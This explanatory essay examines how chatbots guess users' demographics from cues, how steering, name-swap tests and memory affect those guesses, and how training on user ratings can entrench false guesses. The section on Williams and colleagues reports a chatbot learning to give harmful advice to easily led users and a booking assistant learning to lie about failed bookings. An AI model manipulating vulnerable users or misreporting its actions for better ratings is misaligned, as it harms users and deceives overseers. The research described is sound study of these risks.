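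When asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. Indirect questions revealed more. When a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Such effects appeared only for some groups and models, but they show that an auditor who just asks a chatbot directly about the user's traits could miss a guess that affects its other answers.

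### When users say who they are

A chatbot should not need to infer an identity that the user has stated. As long as the topics stayed neutral, the models mostly retained what users had told them, though some retained less than others. By the end of the conversation, Gemma still assigned the highest probability to the user's stated gender in 69% of cases.

Stereotypical topics could override what users had said about themselves. If a white user talked about things associated with another race, for example, the probe read Gemma's state as the stereotyped group more often than as white. Across this and similar cases, 56% to 74% of the readings matched the stereotyped group and 24% to 39% matched the stated group. Llama was resistant to most stereotypes except those about gender, where the probe read the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Topics that clashed with a user's stated gender also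 affected Gemma's answers, and between 7.8% and 26.3% more of its indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped gender.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guess by *steering*, which means changing the model's internal state while it answers. They added a multiple N of the probe's weights for the group the user had stated:

new h = old h + N × w

This raises that group's score by N times the sum of its squared weights, so the probe predicts the stated group when N is large enough. The models' output also changed. At the end of the conversation, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in all of them. The models mentioned it more often in their answers, but when N was too large, they produced only the group's name.

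Steering worked much less well for users who had not stated a group. When the researchers pushed the models' states towards "no information", answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. One possible reason is that adding the "no information" weights does not remove whatever the mention of miso soup contributed. It lowers the score for "Asian" only if those weights point in roughly the opposite direction to the "Asian" weights.

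The correction therefore works best for people who have already told the chatbot who they are. Even for them, a model that mentions the right group more often may not give better answers. A woman who has mentioned her gender may still want camera advice that has nothing to do with it.

### Swapping the name and keeping the question

Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internal state of a commercial chatbot, but they can change a cue and compare the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study that used names as the cue. The study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks and six language models. The researchers gave a model the same request under different names, and a second language model judged whether the answers differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype. On average, this happened in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Further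 training after the models had learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning, lowered the rate.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a chatbot more prejudiced. But the study mainly covered English conversations and common American names, and OpenAI acknowledges that other information about a user probably matters too.

OpenAI still uses a version of this test, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the differences between the answers. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias on them. The company considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the share of answers that differ harmfully by ten. The reported figure is a rough guide to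 everyday use, because a newer model may have different weak points from GPT-4o-mini and the ratio may no longer be ten.

Names are also an imperfect way to vary only a user's apparent group. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a common name may be a single token while a rarer one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) argues that researchers should first check that a model can process the names equally well. Otherwise they might mistake a difference in how well it processes a name for a judgement about people with that name.

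Differences in a model's answers across demographic groups also depend heavily on how the user's identity appears. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared answers across groups in 24 tests for each kind of cue. Only one test showed a significant difference when a name appeared in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), but 20 did when the user's own message included an explicit description. The paper suggests that the model may take such a description as a request for personalisation, even when it is irrelevant to the question. A low rate of bias in a name test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats users who describe themselves.

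*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also complicates the results from probes of models' internal representations. The probes suggested that a few stereotypical topics could have much the same effect as an explicit description of the user, but the paper concludes that models do not directly connect a user's name or conversation history to the same internal representations as an explicit description. The tests used different cues and tasks, so both results may be right in their own settings.

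One remedy is to hide the cue. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models their own answers to the same questions with the identifying details removed. The models then made fairer decisions and flattered users much less, though some sometimes overrode those answers. Unlike steering, this method does not require knowing the user's real group, but someone must remove the cue, which is easy for a name and harder for a dialect or six rounds of questions about food.

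### Training on the ratings of users

The models described so far made their guesses after their training had ended. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model keeps training on users' ratings. In their main experiment on this question, Llama 3 8B was a chatbot giving advice on personal problems, and a second language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

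Most of the simulated users rated good advice highly, but a minority preferred answers that endorsed a harmful habit. Notes about each user, presented as the chatbot's memory, described this minority as easily led and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful answers to the minority and sound ones to everyone else, even when the minority was only 2% of users. It learned to distinguish between the groups without being programmed to, because doing so raised its average rating.

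Because the notes almost explicitly identified which users to treat differently, Williams and colleagues tried other cues. Susceptible users now made up half the population.

| What set the susceptible users apart | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in their first message, with no notes | To treat them differently, faster than with notes about character |
| Faint hints in their first message, with no notes | Little after one exchange, but a clear difference with two |
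| Only what they said later in the conversation | Harmful answers to 75% of them and to 20% of the others |
| A liking for red, while the others liked blue | To treat them differently, faster than with notes about character |

The colour cue shows that a policy can come to depend on a trait that has no bearing on how someone should be treated. In training, liking red did predict which answers a user would rate highly, so a new user who liked red would get the harmful answers even if they were not easily led. The learners in the boat race made a similar mistake when they carried a preference for purple partners into a community where colour was irrelevant.

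When the chatbot had to judge users from the conversation alone, many of its guesses were wrong. With half the users susceptible, about a fifth of the harmful answers went to people who were not. If only 2% of users were susceptible and the rates of harmful answers stayed at 75% for susceptible users and 20% for others, that share would rise to 93%. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change, however, because training reinforces harmful answers less when fewer users reward them.

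Their explanation can be put as a simple condition. If q is the chance that a user is susceptible, a harmful answer raises the average rating when

q × gain from a susceptible user > (1 − q) × loss from any other user

Suppose the gain is 3 points and the loss is 1. The harmful answer then raises the average rating whenever q is above 25%, so the policy would treat a user with a 30% chance of being susceptible as if they were, although they probably are not. More ratings would not correct this, because the policy is trained to raise the average, which doesn't require being right about each user. Some false guesses can therefore survive even though users' ratings reveal them.

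This seems to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning made ChatGPT's answers less stereotyped. Much of the usual training uses paid raters, and Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the person rating its answer. It can learn what pleases raters on average, but it cannot adapt to an individual rater. When users give the ratings, the model has their name, their writing style and perhaps a stored profile, so it can learn to give different people different answers. Whether reinforcement learning makes a chatbot rely more or less on inferred traits may depend on who gives the ratings and what information the model has about them.

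Two safeguards had mixed results. The first added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot kept giving harmful advice, although it scored better on standard safety tests. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In a separate task, a booking assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings. When trained with the filter, it stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

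Standard tests could not detect the problem when only 2% of users were susceptible, because the test questions did not contain the cue. A name-swapping test has the same limitation, so it would not detect a chatbot that treated users differently according to their favourite colour.

### How a false guess could survive the ratings

These experiments suggest a loop that could entrench a false guess about a user. The guess shapes the chatbot's answer, and the user's rating of that answer trains the next policy. The user cannot rate the answer the chatbot would have given someone else, and this same kind of partial feedback misled the nurse.

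Suppose a chatbot can explain statistics with or without equations. Everyone approves of 80% of the explanations with equations and 70% of those without. After an unlucky run of early ratings, the policy estimates that women approve of only 60% of explanations with equations, so it gives them explanations without equations. They approve of 70% of these, as the policy predicts, so their ratings never contradict its false estimate. The women have no reason to complain, because they got a reasonable answer and never saw the better one.

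A wrong guess that annoyed people would lower their ratings, and training would tend to correct it. The wrong guesses most likely to last are therefore those that make answers only slightly worse. Williams and colleagues' chatbot is an exception because the minority's high ratings outweighed the low ones.

Chance also weakens the loop. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a few women would still get equations. If that happened in 1% of 10,000 rated conversations, those 100 or so ratings would expose the mistake, much as making some loans at random would expose a bank's. A company could speed this up by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer.

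A mistaken guess about one person is harder to detect. In 50 rated conversations, a woman would have a 61% chance of never getting an explanation with equations, and if she did get one, a single good rating would be weak evidence against the guess. She might also adapt to the plain explanations and stop asking questions that need equations. Her later conversations would then support the guess, partly because it had changed what she asked.

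### Guesses that carry over to the next conversation

A chatbot without memory loses its guesses about a user when the conversation ends. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can store a memory, either at the user's request or because the model inferred that it might be useful, and can draw on it in later conversations. An inferred trait can therefore persist long after the cue that produced it.

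A chatbot's rules for updating its memory may protect false entries about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines how language models make up user profiles, includes a pilot with eight rounds of conversation. After each message, the model updated its notes on the user's preferences, personality and demographics. It was told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Under that rule, an entry such as "probably a beginner" stays until the user contradicts it, and a user who never sees the entry has little reason to do so. *The Personalization Mirage* uses this rule because deployed memory systems also tend to retain what they have stored, but it acknowledges that the rule favours growing profiles. The pilot is therefore better evidence of differences between models than of how much they would retain without the rule.

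Users do not always know what a chatbot has stored. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people used ChatGPT for software tasks and then answered questions about its memory. Most already knew that ChatGPT could personalise answers, and many liked this when it saved them effort. One participant, after becoming aware of the memories, planned to switch memory off or use temporary chats for some tasks. Others valued memory if it led to helpful answers.

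More memory does not necessarily help a chatbot treat a user as an individual. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving models a demographic profile made their answers match people's values better in five of seven models, but only by making answers more alike within each group. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.1 was also given notes on users' values, drawn from the World Values Survey and presented as memories. The measure of sameness within groups rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The notes seem to have worked as further signs of group membership, so a chatbot could identify a user's group correctly and still misjudge the user.

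The same paper found that models relied on group stereotypes less when the demographic cues were spread over several turns. It recommends that chatbots build up a record of each person's interactions instead of storing demographic labels. This would help only if the record contained what users said and did, since a record of the chatbot's earlier guesses would preserve any mistakes in them.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) makes the full argument about entrenchment, applied to robots that adapt to their users. A stereotype could shape the robot's first model of a person, and the robot could then filter what it learns in ways that stabilise that model, until the model resists correction even when the person's needs change. The paper does not test this argument. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of memory and personalisation described above follows a false guess through a user's ratings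 and into a newly trained policy.

| Link in the loop | Evidence for it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A cue leads to a guess | Internal measurements in three models | The models were small and dated from 2024 |
| The guess changes the answer | Indirect questions, and tests with names and descriptions | Effects vary widely with the cue and the model |
| The guess lasts | Stereotypes that override a stated identity, and stored memories | Little evidence on how often false entries survive in real use |
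| The user rates only the answer received | Follows from how a thumbs-up works | Unknown how often ratings expose a wrong guess |
| Ratings train a policy that depends on inferred traits | Williams and colleagues' simulations | No real users |

Evidence from companies only partly supports the last link. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trained the router that chose which model answered each request, using signals such as which responses users preferred and when they switched models. Users' reactions were therefore already training part of a widely used chatbot, but that part did not write the answers. OpenAI also lists information from users among GPT-5.6's training data, but this does not show that ratings taught the model to treat inferred groups differently.

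A direct test would randomly assign some volunteers a false but harmless profile, such as "prefers explanations without equations", and train the chatbot on their ratings for several rounds. One group would rate only answers written to fit the profile, while a comparison group would also rate versions written without it. If the profile kept affecting answers only in the first group, the likely cause would be missing feedback on the other version. If the volunteers also began to ask simpler questions, the chatbot's answers would have started to make the profile true.
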